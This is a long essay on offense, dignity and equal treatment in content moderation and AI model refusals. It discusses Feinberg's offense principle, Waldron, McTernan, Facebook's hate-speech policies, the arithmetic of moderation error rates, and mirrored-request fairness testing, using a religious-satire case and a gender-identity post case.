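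Hart, Devlin's critic, warned that if offense of this kind counted for much, people would keep only the "liberty to do those things to which no one seriously objects", even in private. Mill had already dismissed such complaints, writing that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for his own opinion and the feeling of someone else who is offended that he holds it, any more than between an owner's wish to keep a purse and a thief's wish to take it. Wright replies that this comparison assumes we already know who owns the purse.

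Feinberg posed a dilemma for people who want the law to stop conduct they never witness. If they rely on the offense principle, their complaint has to be about their own discomfort, which carries little weight in the balancing test when its only cause is knowing that the conduct happens in private. That complaint also misdescribes what bothers them, since they think the act would be wrong even if they had never heard of it. If they rely instead on the wrongness of the act, they are appealing to legal moralism, the view that the law may forbid immoral conduct even if it harms nobody and directly offends nobody, and liberals reject that view. Feinberg expected the moral fervor of people who saw this to escape "like air through a punctured inner tube".

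The dilemma weakens the believers' objection to the private sketch. If they object because the sketch pains them, they can avoid nearly all of that pain. If they object because mocking the founder is wrong, they are asking the company to enforce a rule of their religion on people who have left it. The same dilemma applies to a former believer who has never asked for such a sketch but is furious to read that an assistant refuses to write one. That person needs an argument against the policy that doesn't depend on their anger about it.

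Brubaker doubted that the dilemma would persuade anyone who was not already a liberal. A reader horrified by the mutilation of a corpse who hears that liberals by definition cannot act on that horror may give up liberalism instead. A company has even less reason to be persuaded, since it need not be neutral in the way a liberal state should be. A religious publisher could build an assistant that never mocks its religion's founder and say openly that such mockery is sinful. A company cannot give that answer if it offers one assistant to both believers and former believers and tells them it takes no side.

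Feinberg allowed two exceptions. The first covers conduct that someone advertises so loudly that people cannot avoid knowing about it. His example was a neon sign advertising tickets to bestiality and meals of human flesh. A company that put up billboards inviting people to "roast any prophet" would come close to this. The second covers people with a personal connection to the act, such as a widow who learns that researchers have smashed her husband's face in an experiment. Believers who love the founder like a parent could claim this exception. The comparison has some force, but the widow's particular bond with one man sets her apart from everyone else who finds the experiment revolting. Millions of people share a connection to the founder, including former believers, who also grew up with him and whose lives he shaped whether they wanted it or not.

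Another way around the dilemma is to claim harm instead of offense. Wright notes that some believers think God will punish them if they fail to stop other people's blasphemy, so they see the private sketch as a threat. A moderator should then ask for the same kind of evidence as for any other claim of harm, and can't accept this one without accepting the theology behind it.

Simester and von Hirsch would make an audience a condition of most offensive wrongs. In their account, nobody can be guilty of exhibitionism if no one sees the act. They point out that Feinberg, by contrast, admitted that a state could in principle prohibit private conduct if the mere thought of it upset enough people.

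### The case for taking profound offense seriously

Cohen-Almagor, a political scientist who has written about offense since the early 1990s, became interested in the subject through the case of Skokie, a Chicago suburb where hundreds of Holocaust survivors lived. In 1977, Frank Collin, the leader of a small Nazi party, announced a demonstration there and said he had picked the place to offend Jews. American courts upheld his right to hold it. The survivors could confront men in Nazi uniforms or stay home behind drawn curtains, knowing the men were outside, and even Feinberg accepted that curtains and earplugs could not have spared them.

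Cohen-Almagor thinks that the courts, and liberals in general, treat offense as trivial because they assume listeners can choose how to respond. The free speech scholar C. Edwin Baker argued for this view on the grounds that words hurt only through the listener's own interpretation. Cohen-Almagor answers that some people have no such choice, because the pain is too sudden and too deep. He describes a taxi driver in Brisbane who unloaded his luggage, told him "I hate Jews" and drove off, an incident Cohen-Almagor still remembered vividly more than twenty years later.

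His proposal covers only offense so severe that it is "morally on a par with physical harm". He wants judges to identify it by considering the content and manner of the speech, how long and how often it occurs, the speaker's intentions, whether people can avoid it, anything that softens its effect, and its likely consequences. He also wants them to consult psychologists. When survivors' organizations objected to an Israeli documentary whose title means "Good Holocaust", he advised asking psychologists how the posters would affect survivors, and changing the title if the distress might be severe enough.

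On these criteria, the private sketch probably stays within the limits. The user doesn't want to hurt anyone and does it only once, and no believer has to see it. A billboard showing the sketch in a very religious neighborhood would not be permissible, since Cohen-Almagor would ban anti-religious statements there. But he does not treat avoidability as decisive. He describes how the Israel Festival dropped plans for the conductor Daniel Barenboim to perform Wagner, whose music the Nazis had used at their ceremonies. Barenboim had suggested keeping Wagner out of concerts for season-ticket holders, so that only people who wanted to hear the music would be in the hall. Many survivors were still offended by the knowledge that an orchestra was playing it somewhere in the country.

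Cohen-Almagor excludes the offense racists feel at the sight of an interracial couple, because it comes from a morally deficient source. Few people would object to that example, but the exclusion requires the judgment about reasonable feelings that Feinberg tried to avoid. In Case 1, each side says the other's offense comes from prejudice, against trans people or against women and religious believers. The exclusion can't help until someone has settled which side is right.

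The emphasis on consequences is harder to defend. Cohen-Almagor recalls that nearly 250 people died in the violence after a Danish newspaper published cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad in 2005, and he asks speakers to consider whether their freedom to ridicule is worth the risk to bystanders. This is reasonable advice for a cartoonist, but an assistant that applied it as a rule would give the most protection to groups with violent members and the least to groups that protest peacefully. Peaceful believers would have good reason to resent that, as would former believers whose old communities have a history of threatening people who leave.

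### Simpson's objection: restrictions can breed offense

Simpson, a philosopher, accepts Feinberg's starting point that offense can interfere with people's freedom. But he worries that regulating offense will produce more of it, a problem he calls the Backfiring Problem.

Simpson's argument begins by distinguishing raw from processed offense. Raw offense is an immediate reaction, such as the recoil most people feel at a photograph of a face maimed by a gunshot. Processed offense is a lasting grievance that depends on what the person takes the episode to mean. A reader who finds the photograph in a book about the horrors of war will probably recover quickly, while someone who sees it in a Facebook feed may stew over it and want something done.

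People learn what such episodes mean partly from the society around them. Simpson thinks law contributes to this, as when strict regulation helped make smoking look seedy. A law against offensive conduct likewise signals that feelings of offense are important and that other people should attend to them. Someone who might have shrugged off an initial reaction is then a little more likely to let it develop into a sincere grievance.

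One reply is that noise laws do not seem to have made people more sensitive to noise. Simpson answers that foul smells and piercing sounds bother people in much the same way everywhere, whereas what counts as an affront varies widely between cultures, so sensitivity to affronts has more room to grow. Another reply is that some grievances ought to grow. Rules against sexual harassment, for example, rightly encouraged victims to take seriously what they had been told to ignore. Simpson agrees about harassment, which is a harm, and is willing to extend the point to offensive conduct that is plainly wrong. He denies that it helps with religious satire, because people disagree deeply about whether such satire is wrong.

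A bigger problem is that Simpson offers no data on whether offense rises after a law against it, and he admits that his claims are "at least partly hostage to empirical fortune". A law might cause some offense and still prevent more than it causes. He also concedes that a Feinbergian could accept everything he says, because the offense principle supports only prohibitions that would probably be effective. The Backfiring Problem is therefore best treated as a risk to check for in each case. In a footnote, Cohen-Almagor dismisses Simpson's article as unsatisfactory without addressing its argument.

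Simpson does not extend his argument to laws against hate speech, since their main defenders rely on harm. Nor does he think that minorities should simply become less easily offended. He thinks conflicts over offense are worse for them than for other people, so campaigns to reduce such conflicts should not put the burden on them.

The mechanism could work in both directions. If a company tightens its rules every time believers protest, more believers will learn to see jokes as grounds for protest. If it loosens them every time a screenshot of a refusal spreads online, more users will learn to see refusals as outrages. Simpson's premises support both predictions, and a company that watches only one kind of complaint will miss the effect on the other group.

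Some thinkers would not try to minimize offense. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron reads Mill as welcoming moral distress, because it shows that people are confronting a challenge to their beliefs. Wright objects that distress may just as easily lead to distrust and polarization. In Case 2, Waldron's account might fit a believer who reads the sketch and argues with its author, but it almost certainly doesn't fit one who finds the sketch under a funeral notice.

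### From criminal law to an assistant's answers

Feinberg wrote the test for legislators deciding what to make a crime, and only part of it applies to a company deciding what its assistant will write. The company's threshold for acting on offense should be lower than a state's, since a refusal brings no fine or criminal record. Simester and von Hirsch argue that a state needs a plausible claim of wrongdoing before it punishes anyone, because punishment condemns. A plain refusal condemns nobody, which is another reason a company may act on milder offense. But if the assistant adds that the request was disrespectful, it mildly rebukes the user on moral grounds, and the company should be able to say what the user did wrong.

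Scale is a reason for more caution about refusing. A rule for an assistant applies to everyone who makes the request, usually before anyone knows where the text will end up. Suppose 100,000 users ask for the sketch in a year and 2,000 of them post it where believers will see it. Refusing everyone would frustrate 98,000 people whose sketches would have bothered nobody in order to stop 2,000, some of whom would find another way to write it. The platforms where those 2,000 sketches appear are better placed to apply Feinberg's test because they have information about the place, the likely audience and sometimes the motive. An assistant should take such information into account when it has it, for example when it posts material on a user's behalf or when a user says the sketch is meant to make a devout aunt cry on her birthday.

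Believers can fairly answer that the 2,000 sketches might have been 50 if people had to write them themselves. Assistants make mockery easier to produce, and frequency is one of the factors on Cohen-Almagor's list. This is a good argument for declining to write five hundred variations for someone who wants to flood a religious forum, but not for declining to write a single sketch.

Of the factors in Feinberg's test, extent transfers worst to AI systems. Simester and von Hirsch complained that Feinberg's approach risks "aesthetic majoritarianism", in which the most widespread dislikes win. An assistant used around the world would make this worse. If its developer counted how many people a joke might offend, the assistant would protect the founder of a religion with a billion followers from ridicule but not the founder of one with ten thousand, although a follower of the small religion may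 be hurt just as much. It would also treat former believers unequally, writing a sketch for those who had left the small religion and refusing one to those who had left the large one.

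## Should the two claims count equally?

Counting how many people take offense favors the largest groups. A company could correct for this by giving extra weight to complaints from groups that are small, disliked or often attacked. It could also apply the same rule to everyone, regardless of group. Much of the argument about bias in moderation is over which of these corrections is fair.

The argument for unequal weight goes roughly like this:

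1. The damage speech does depends on how vulnerable its targets are and how often people attack them.
2. Groups differ in both respects.
3. Membership in a group is a usable sign of a person's vulnerability.
4. A system may therefore treat the same words differently depending on whom they are about.

The argument for equal weight has a different starting point:

1. Like words deserve like standards.
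2. Anyone who ranks groups by vulnerability needs a theory of who oppresses whom, and people disagree deeply about such theories.
3. A company whose system serves hundreds of millions of people should not impose one on them.
4. Special protection can itself demean the people who receive it.
5. A system should therefore give both groups' claims the same weight.

People on both sides of Case 1 make each argument. Trans users often make the first, but so do some of the women who oppose them, who argue that women are vulnerable to men.

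### Facebook's experience with both

Fortune (2017) drew attention to a training slide on which Facebook asked its content reviewers which of three groups it protected: female drivers, black children or white men. The answer was white men. Facebook's list of protected traits included race and sex but not age or driving, and a group lost protection if its description included an unlisted trait. The rule treated all races and both sexes alike, yet black children got less protection than white men because they were children.

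Facebook's detection software ignored race too. As a result, according to Nieman Lab (2020), it deleted posts describing discrimination because they often criticized white people. In 2019, the company's researchers asked thousands of users to rank abusive posts. According to Axios' *Facebook sidelined hate speech study* (2021), respondents, including white conservatives, consistently ranked posts aimed at minorities as the most harmful, but the software was most aggressive about comments that denigrated white people.

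Facebook then moved toward weighing the claims unequally, as Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly reported in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (2020). Engineers began rebuilding the software to prioritize policing attacks on groups such as Black, Muslim, Jewish and LGBTQ users. The software would mark comments about "whites" and "men" as "low sensitivity", according to Fox Business' *Facebook ditches racially neutral approach to policing hate speech*.

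The survey suggests that people with different politics agree about the worst abuse more than people who argue for equal weight assume. But respondents ranked different posts rather than versions of the same post with the groups swapped. The worst examples included obscene racist and sexist comments about progressive congresswomen. These comments were aimed at minorities, but they may also have been uglier than the rest. A company could prioritize such posts for their severity alone. The "low sensitivity" label goes further by lowering a comment's priority because of the group it mentions.

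### Dignity and hurt feelings

Waldron's *Dignity and Defamation* offers a case for unequal weight that does not depend on how anyone feels. Waldron defines dignity as a person's status as a member of society in good standing, whom others must treat as an equal. People who have this status can go to work, rent a room or take their children to school without wondering whether others will accept them. He calls this confidence "assurance" and thinks a decent society owes it to everyone.

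Suppose a hotel puts up a "Christians only" sign. A Jewish family may not want a room, and may be too used to such signs to feel much about this one. But they and everyone else on the street still learn from it that someone nearby regards them as less than equal. If enough signs go up, the family can no longer count on ordinary treatment anywhere in town. Waldron describes two other ways to attack a group's standing: false claims that its members are criminals or terrorists, and degrading images, such as posters that show Black people as apes. He worries more about lasting, visible attacks like these than about an insult shouted in the heat of the moment.

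Waldron uses history to explain why minorities need this protection more than other targets do. In 1798, when the American federal government looked weak enough to fall, Congress made it a crime to publish scandalous attacks on it. Such prosecutions came to look absurd once the government was strong enough to shrug off its critics. Waldron argues that minorities cannot yet shrug off attacks in the same way, because their equal standing is still "a recent and fragile achievement". On this view, members of minorities matter no more than anyone else, but the equal standing everyone is entitled to is less secure for them.

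The causal part of the argument is open to doubt. Seglow (2016), in *Hate Speech, Dignity and Self-Respect*, notes that a person's standing also depends on friendships, schools, jobs, the law and the media, so someone might keep it in a society that tolerates hate speech. He quotes Simpson (2013), who in *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech* called the claim that they could not an "exercise in consequentialist speculation". Waldron says the main aim of hate speech laws is to reduce visible hatred itself, and he does not try to prove that they reduce discrimination. A platform can reduce visible hatred by deleting posts, but how much assurance anyone gains from that remains an empirical question.

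Seglow also objects that the right to speak is partly a matter of dignity, so the speaker's dignity has to be weighed against the target's. Waldron accepts that both sides' dignity is at stake but thinks that attacks on a group's basic standing are serious enough to outweigh the speaker's claim. Seglow would replace dignity with self-respect. He argues that hate speakers have no moral reason to respect themselves for their hate speech, so they lose nothing by that measure when someone stops them. His argument helps only after a moderator has decided that the speech is hateful, which the two sides in Case 1 dispute.

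Waldron's answer to Case 2 is fairly clear. He would protect Muslims against the claim that they are all terrorists, but he would not protect the founder of their religion. He thought republishing the Danish cartoons of Muhammad was unnecessary and offensive, but that the law should tolerate them. Believers therefore have no dignity claim against a sketch that mocks the founder, however much they love him, unless it uses him to portray his followers as subhuman or criminal. A refusal does not lower the former believers' standing either, although they could complain if the assistant called them bigots for asking.

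### Whether either side of Case 1 can claim dignity

The trans users can argue that the post in Case 1 attacks their standing, even though it contains no accusation of crime, no degrading image and no call to exclude anyone. Readers who conclude from it that a trans woman is deluded or lying about herself may not believe much else she says. She also cannot count on strangers to treat her as the person she says she is.

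Their opponents reply that someone can disagree about what makes a person a woman and still accept that trans people have the same rights as everyone else. Waldron allows for this reply when he discusses a Canadian court case. A man named Owens had published an advertisement citing Bible passages against homosexuality, and in 2006 an appeal court ruled for him because it saw the advertisement as a contribution to an ongoing debate about sexual identity and public policy. Waldron broadly agrees, but adds that a sticker saying the only right gay people have is "the right to die" would deserve punishment, because the debate about their basic standing is over.

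By this test, the bare statement in Case 1 probably stays up, since people are still arguing about sex and gender in sports, prisons and bathrooms. "Trans women are predators" would fail, as would a notice that trans people are not welcome in a shop. But somebody has to decide which debates are over, and trans users may fairly say that majorities once treated gay people's equality as an open question too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* raises a related worry, that definitions based on dignity can make it hard to tell attacks on a group's standing from contentious political speech.

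The women and believers can also make a dignity claim, though a weaker one. When a platform deletes a post as hateful, it tells the author that decent people do not say such things, and someone whose posts keep disappearing may feel like a second-class participant. But the platform has acted against a statement, not the standing of women or believers. Believers would have a stronger claim against a post saying that Christians are bigots who should not be allowed to teach. The trans users' claim is closer to Waldron's idea because the post is about what they are, though neither claim is as clear as his examples.

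### Taking offense as a way to resist

The political philosopher Emily McTernan thinks that Feinberg misdescribed offense. In *On Giving and Taking Offence* (McTernan, 2024), she argues that it is a distinct emotion and not the mixture of disgust, annoyance and embarrassment that his bus ride produces. According to the definition from her book that Bennett (2024) quotes in *Should I get angry*, a person who takes offense:

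- perceives something as an affront to their social standing, as they understand that standing;
- feels estranged, perhaps only for a moment, from whoever did it;
- tends to withdraw a little as a result, for example by leaving an awkward silence.

McTernan's examples are mostly small. A colleague interrupts a woman in a meeting, or uses a man's title but not hers. Each act is trivial, but she thinks that many of them together help to keep a social hierarchy in place. By raising an eyebrow, the woman refuses the lower position and shows everyone in the room that the behavior is not acceptable. McTernan therefore sees taking offense as a way of standing up for oneself, not as a sign of fragility.

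This supports the first premise of the argument for unequal weight. In McTernan's account, some affronts matter only because of the unjust conditions around them. If nobody doubted that women belonged in meetings, the interruption would merely be rude. She also gives a reason not to take complaints at face value. Harvard Gazette's *Why are you so offended?* (2024) reports her telling an audience that an eminent professor can get a response with a raised eyebrow, while a student may have to make more of a fuss. A company that acts on the complaints that are hardest to ignore will tend to help people who already have influence.

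But a person can be wrong about their own standing. Bennett describes an aggressive man in a pub who confronts a stranger for staring at him. Bennett uses the example to question whether offense always leads to withdrawal, but it also shows that someone can sincerely perceive an affront where there may be none. A religious leader used to deference could take offense at ordinary criticism. McTernan defends offense on moral grounds only when it resists treatment as less than an equal, so a moderator still needs to know who is being treated that way, and in Case 1 both sides say they are.

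*Toward a Theory of Offense* (Liu, 2021) proposes a test that does not require ranking the groups. On this account, people take offense when someone breaks a norm they endorse, and their offense is apt only if everyone could live by that norm. A trans user who endorses "never contradict what people say they are" could not contradict a stranger who claims to be a prophet. A believer who endorses "never stop people from stating sincere convictions" would have to let sincere critics call the religion a fraud. Either side can narrow its norm to avoid this result, but must then explain why the narrower version isn't just an exception for itself.

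McTernan's defense of taking offense supports answering offensive posts more than removing them. In the Prindle Institute's *Taking Offense with Emily McTernan*, she says that some posts harm marginalized groups so much that platforms should delete them. But she is troubled by companies that set speech rules without answering to users, and mentions someone Facebook banned for writing "all men are scum" in a post about the MeToo movement. Offense is part of a public negotiation over how people should treat each other, and that negotiation cannot happen in public if software deletes the offending remark within seconds. In Case 1, her account gives trans users good reason to answer the post and other readers good reason to listen, but it gives the platform less reason to take the post down.

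### How well group membership indicates vulnerability

The first two premises for unequal weight are plausible. Hearing an insult every day can wear someone down in a way that hearing it once a year does not, and some groups receive far more abuse than others. But these premises don't show that deleting one post helps the most-attacked group most. If its members see a hundred such posts a day, they may not notice that one is gone. The premises therefore support a rule that removes most of those posts better than they support a decision to delete one.

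The third premise is less secure. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compared how often members of different groups wanted a platform to remove identical comments. The predicted probability of wanting a comment removed was 0.33 for lesbian, gay and bisexual participants and 0.31 for others. The differences by race were larger, with probabilities of 0.39 for Asian participants, 0.35 for Black participants and 0.33 for Hispanic participants. But Asian participants and women did not rate the comments as more toxic than their counterparts did, so something else must explain why they wanted removal more often. The study measured what people want a platform to do, which is at best an indirect sign of how much the comments would harm them.

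Members of the same group can differ in what they need. A trans teenager in a small town and a well-known trans author, for example, may need different things from the same platform. These differences matter more for some decisions than for others. A moderator who believes one person's complaint because of that person's group will often be wrong about the individual. Whether a rule about statements that concern a whole group is justified depends on how those statements affect its members overall, so the rule can be justified even if many members don't mind the statements. The rule can also go wrong if the members most likely to complain are unlike the rest.

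Group membership is least useful for weighing claims across borders. Christians are a majority in some countries and a persecuted minority in others, and the same is true of Muslims and Hindus. Suppose the believers in Case 2 are a small, unpopular minority in the user's country, but believers of the same faith control the government next door and imprison people who leave the faith. The argument for unequal weight then favors believers in the user's country and former believers next door. A single worldwide ranking of the two groups would be wrong in one of the countries, and an assistant often doesn't know where a user is or where a sketch will end up.

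*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook censored during the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians, recommends adapting moderation to near-real-time feedback from different communities. This could correct mistakes that distant reviewers would miss, such as software associating a legitimate hashtag with a terrorist group. But moderators would still have to decide whose feedback should prevail when two communities in one conflict report each other.

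In Case 1, each side is vulnerable in a different way. Trans people face contempt for being trans, women face violence from men, and some of the believers belong to religious or ethnic minorities. McTernan acknowledges that people often have standing in one respect and lack it in another. A company cannot add these up into one score, but it can narrow the comparison, without settling it, by asking which vulnerability the decision would affect. Leaving the post up may worsen the contempt that trans people face. Removing it makes it harder for women to argue about who should enter their spaces, but has no obvious effect on their risk of violence. Any such effect would depend on the outcome of that argument and on who is right about it.

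A system with a correct theory still has to know when to apply it. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 16,000 questions. The right answer treats two groups differently in half of them and alike in the other half. Some answers are factual, as with the American draft, which applies to men but not women. Others rest on a value judgment, such as the view that assuming a Muslim is a terrorist is more harmful than assuming an atheist is one.

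Wang and colleagues scored each model separately on how often it recognized a difference when there was one and how often the differences it drew were warranted. They tested ten models, all from 2024 or earlier. Two were almost perfect on older fairness tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on either measure. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognizing real differences, while encouraging them to notice differences led them to draw more unwarranted ones. A later paper, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), argues that models treat groups identically as a shortcut, which does not prove that they cannot tell the groups apart. In either case, telling a model to protect vulnerable groups more would probably lead it to add some protection where it isn't warranted. Wang and colleagues warn that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair and can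 make differences between them seem fixed.

### Testing the case for one rule

The first premise for equal weight is that similar words should be judged by similar standards. This lets users know in advance what the rule allows and gives reviewers less room to favor their own side. But the premise doesn't specify what makes words similar. If similarity depends only on wording, the premise is hard to defend, because "go home" means one thing to guests at the end of a party and another to an immigrant family. If it depends on how the words affect people, then vulnerability may be part of what makes two statements different, and someone who favors unequal weight can accept the premise too.

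The second premise is strongest in the middle of the range. It takes a lot of social theory to rank working-class white men against university-educated women of color, or trans women against religious women, but not much to see that a group whose members are being driven from their homes is more vulnerable than the group driving them out. *"Hate Speech" and the New Tyranny over the Mind*, an essay published by both the Heritage Foundation and the Claremont Institute, objects that advocates of restriction define harm in "the broadest, most malleable ways" and apply it to groups they have selected. Harcourt described the same stretching of the concept of harm, but found it on every side.

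Defenders of unequal weight reply that identical treatment also rests on a theory. Somebody chose the list of protected traits and decided that history should not count, and Wang and colleagues cite critics who think color-blindness helps preserve existing inequality. Both approaches do rest on theories, but the theory behind unequal weight is harder to accept for people who disagree about who is oppressed. They can often accept a ban on attacks based on race, but a ranking of races by vulnerability would require some of them to endorse the opposite of what they believe.

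The third premise is about scale. Scale makes a mistaken ranking worse because the system repeats the mistake for everyone. It does the same to a crude rule that treats every group identically, such as the Facebook rule that did not protect black children. Scale is a better argument for using local information and letting users adjust what they see than for either kind of rule.

The fourth premise also comes from the Claremont and Heritage essay, which contrasts a republic of rational citizens who govern themselves with a country of oppressed groups whose "fragile identities" need shelter from criticism. An assistant that jokes about every religion except one seems to imply that this religion's followers cannot take a joke or are dangerous, and many of them would resent both suggestions. Waldron and McTernan can partly answer this objection because they base protection on a person's standing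 rather than on a delicate temperament. Few people think a law against "Christians only" signs implies that Jews are fragile. Protection is more likely to demean a group when the threat to its standing is slight, when its members did not want protection, or when the company assumes that all of them are upset.

The premises support treating a group's vulnerability mainly as evidence of harm, since the same sentence may drive one group off a platform and leave another unaffected. Vulnerability is much less relevant as a reason to give offense itself extra weight. If a joke only annoys two people, it is hard to see why one person's annoyance should count for more because of their group.

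### Four meanings of equal treatment

People who demand equal treatment may have different things in mind, and a system can satisfy one of them while failing another.

| Meaning | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer | The assistant writes a sketch about either founder, or about neither | Refusing everybody also satisfies it |
| The same standard | One rule for both groups, applied to the facts of each case | Reviewers can disagree about the facts, and the rule itself can be badly drawn |
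| The same error rate | The system misses violations, and removes acceptable posts, equally often for both groups | Someone has to decide which removals were errors |
| The same share of removals | Each group loses the same percentage of its posts | Takes no account of what the posts contain |

Both sides can agree to apply the same standard to every group and still disagree about the answer. A group's circumstances hardly matter under a rule such as "remove posts that use a slur". They matter a great deal under "remove posts that make people afraid to take part", which may prohibit a sentence about one group and allow the same sentence about another. Some of the dispute about weight is therefore about whether a rule should refer to words or to effects.

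The last two meanings conflict whenever two groups break a rule at different rates. Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 posts, and 200 of group A's posts break the rule, compared with 100 of group B's. The moderation system is equally accurate for both groups, removing 90% of the posts that break the rule and mistakenly removing 5% of those that don't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 200 | 100 |
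| Correct removals | 180 | 90 |
| Mistaken removals | 40 | 45 |
| All removals | 220 | 135 |
| Share of the group's posts removed | 22% | 13.5% |
| Share of removals that are mistakes | 18% | 33% |

Both groups can accurately complain about a system that has the same error rates for each. Group A loses far more of its posts, while a third of group B's removals are mistakes, compared with less than a fifth of group A's.

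To equalize the share of removals, the company could remove 85 more posts from group B. Only 10 of group B's remaining posts break the rule, so at least 75 of these removals would be mistakes. The rate of mistaken removals in group B would rise from 5% to at least 13%. The company could instead restore 85 of group A's posts. Even if these included all 40 posts removed by mistake, the other 45 would break the rule, and the company would catch only 67.5% of group A's violations instead of 90%.

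The same conflict arises with other numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group's posts that break the rule, *t* the share of those posts that the system removes, and *f* the share of acceptable posts that it removes. The system removes *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* of the group's posts, which equals *f* + *p*(*t* − *f*). If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, the total shares removed can match only when *t* equals *f*. The system would then remove acceptable posts at the same rate as bad ones, which is no better than removing posts at random.

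Comparing each side's share of removals therefore does not prove whether enforcement is biased or fair. But *p* depends on the rule. The share of violations rises on one side of Case 1 if the company decides that "trans women are men" breaks the rule, and on the other if it decides that calling someone a transphobe is an insult. A company that explains its removals by different rates of rule-breaking still has to justify the rule.

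### When swapping the groups gives a true mirror

Testers use mirrored requests, which are identical except for the swapped groups or viewpoints, to check whether a system gives the same answer. If an assistant writes a joke about Methodists who can't cook but refuses the same joke about Lutherans, the refusal needs an explanation. The method works only if the swap changes nothing else that matters.

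First, the words have to keep their meaning when one group is swapped for the other. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) gives the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so software that scores them differently may be working correctly.

The facts also have to stay the same. An assistant is not biased for saying that American men must register for the draft and women need not. In Case 2, if one founder had many wives and the other never married, a tester who swaps only the names in a request for a joke about the wives would be asking for a joke that makes no sense.

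The groups must also be suitable counterparts. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) matches each of 34 terms for eight marginalized groups with a term for a dominant group, such as "black" with "white". It changes only that term in a sentence and compares the toxicity scores that commercial moderation services give the two versions. Matching is harder for political topics. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares related topics, one associated with the left and one with the right, and has a model grade the difference in treatment from 0 to 2. This can reveal a slanted tone that a test with identical wording would miss, but the result depends on whether the two topics are comparable.

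Both requests should also be in the same language. *Clash of Languages* (2026) scored answers to pairs of requests for and against the same position, and found that a model's political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. A tester who asks for one side in English and the other in Arabic would confuse the effect of the language with the effect of the side.

No claim about another group exactly mirrors Case 1. "Women who are not trans are men" has the right form, but nobody believes it and no campaign uses it. "Mormons are not Christians" comes closer, since it contradicts what a group says about itself and many people believe it for religious reasons, but it has no connection to arguments about bathrooms or sports. Testers can instead mirror the viewpoints by asking an assistant for one essay arguing that trans women are men and another arguing that they are women. This shows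 whether the assistant helps both sides equally, but not whether the two essays would do equal harm.

Differences in vulnerability are the most contested reason to reject a mirrored pair. The 2018 paper would exclude pairs in which stereotypes make one group more vulnerable, because requiring the same score for both could hurt that group. But if testers exclude every such pair, they can't discover whether a system protects vulnerable groups too much. It is better to exclude pairs whose meaning or facts change when the groups are swapped, keep those that differ only in the groups' vulnerability, and publish the gap in scores. People who favor unequal weight can then argue that vulnerability justifies a gap of that size, and their opponents can see how large a difference they are being asked to accept.

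## What a report of emotional harm shows

A company needs to know what speech does to people before it can judge how large a gap in treatment a group's vulnerability justifies. Usually it has only their own accounts, such as a user reporting a post as traumatizing or telling an assistant that its refusal was insulting. These accounts can be sincere and still leave open whether anyone did anything wrong. In interviews for *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression* (2025), a person with a severe phobia of centipedes described throwing and breaking a phone after seeing a picture of one. A military veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) said that any political content was a powerful trigger. Their distress is a good reason to let them filter what they see, but not to remove pictures of centipedes and political content for everyone else.

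### Why both sides see a victim

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues argue that people judge acts by comparing them with a mental template of someone intentionally hurting a vulnerable victim. The closer the match, the worse the act seems. A CEO who burns a child alive fits the template perfectly, while a teething baby who bites a fighting champion's hand hardly fits it. Gray's group also thinks that people perceive harm quickly and intuitively, rather than inventing it afterward to justify a verdict. If so, the pattern Harcourt found, in which every side claims harm, may be less tactical than it seems.

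People who share the template can still disagree about who is easily hurt. In *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, Womick, Goya-Tocchetto, Gray and colleagues asked Americans whether various targets were "especially vulnerable" to harm, mistreatment and victimization, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). They grouped the targets into four clusters and correlated the ratings with how conservative each respondent was. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

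| Targets | Online sample of 932: average rating | Correlation with conservatism | Religious sample of 1,832: average rating | Correlation with conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "Othered": undocumented immigrants, Muslims, transgender people | 3.87 | −0.47 | 3.64 | −0.41 |
| The environment: rainforests, reefs, the Earth | 4.06 | −0.36 | 3.77 | −0.25 |
| The "Powerful": authorities, state troopers, corporate leaders | 2.45 | 0.29 | 2.72 | 0.15 |
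| The "Divine": God, Jesus, the Bible | 1.78 | 0.26 | 2.46 | 0.08 |

The strongest of these correlations, −0.47, means that political orientation accounts for about 22% of the variation in the ratings. Womick told Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, that extreme liberals and extreme conservatives both rated transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and CEOs. The gap was very wide for the liberals and much narrower for the conservatives. Giving these groups' claims of harm unequal weight will probably seem natural to people who see a wide gap and unfair to those who see a narrow one.

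In a separate study of 396 people, conservatives tended to rate the Bible and the American flag as more vulnerable and more alive than liberals did. The believer in Case 2 who says that a sketch wounds the founder may therefore mean it more literally than an outsider assumes. But few people gave high ratings, and even the religious sample rated the divine below the middle of the scale on average.

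Womick and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they told 506 people about a CEO who hurries past a homeless man asking for money. Participants who first wrote a few sentences about how the CEO might be vulnerable rated her behavior as less wrong than a control group did (3.85 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Writing about the homeless man's vulnerability made almost no difference (4.38), perhaps because people already thought of him as vulnerable. The experiment suggests that a reviewer who has just read one side's account of its suffering may judge the case differently from one who has read both.

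The main rival account, moral foundations theory, holds that conservatives rely on loyalty, authority and purity as well as on harm and fairness. On that theory, the believers in Case 2 may be reacting to desecration and calling it "harm" because that is the nearest word a moderator will accept. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, in the version published by Womick, Kubin and colleagues in 2026, reports that assumptions about vulnerability usually explain the link between ideology and moral judgment better than moral foundations do. In the earlier paper, these assumptions added modestly to what politics and moral foundations already explained. Ratings of how vulnerable the divine is explained a further 4% of the variation in how wrong people thought it was to burn a Bible or use a cross as firewood. Ratings of how vulnerable the "Othered" are explained a further 5% for two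 other scenarios, one of which was making a transgender person use the bathroom of their birth sex. All the participants were American.

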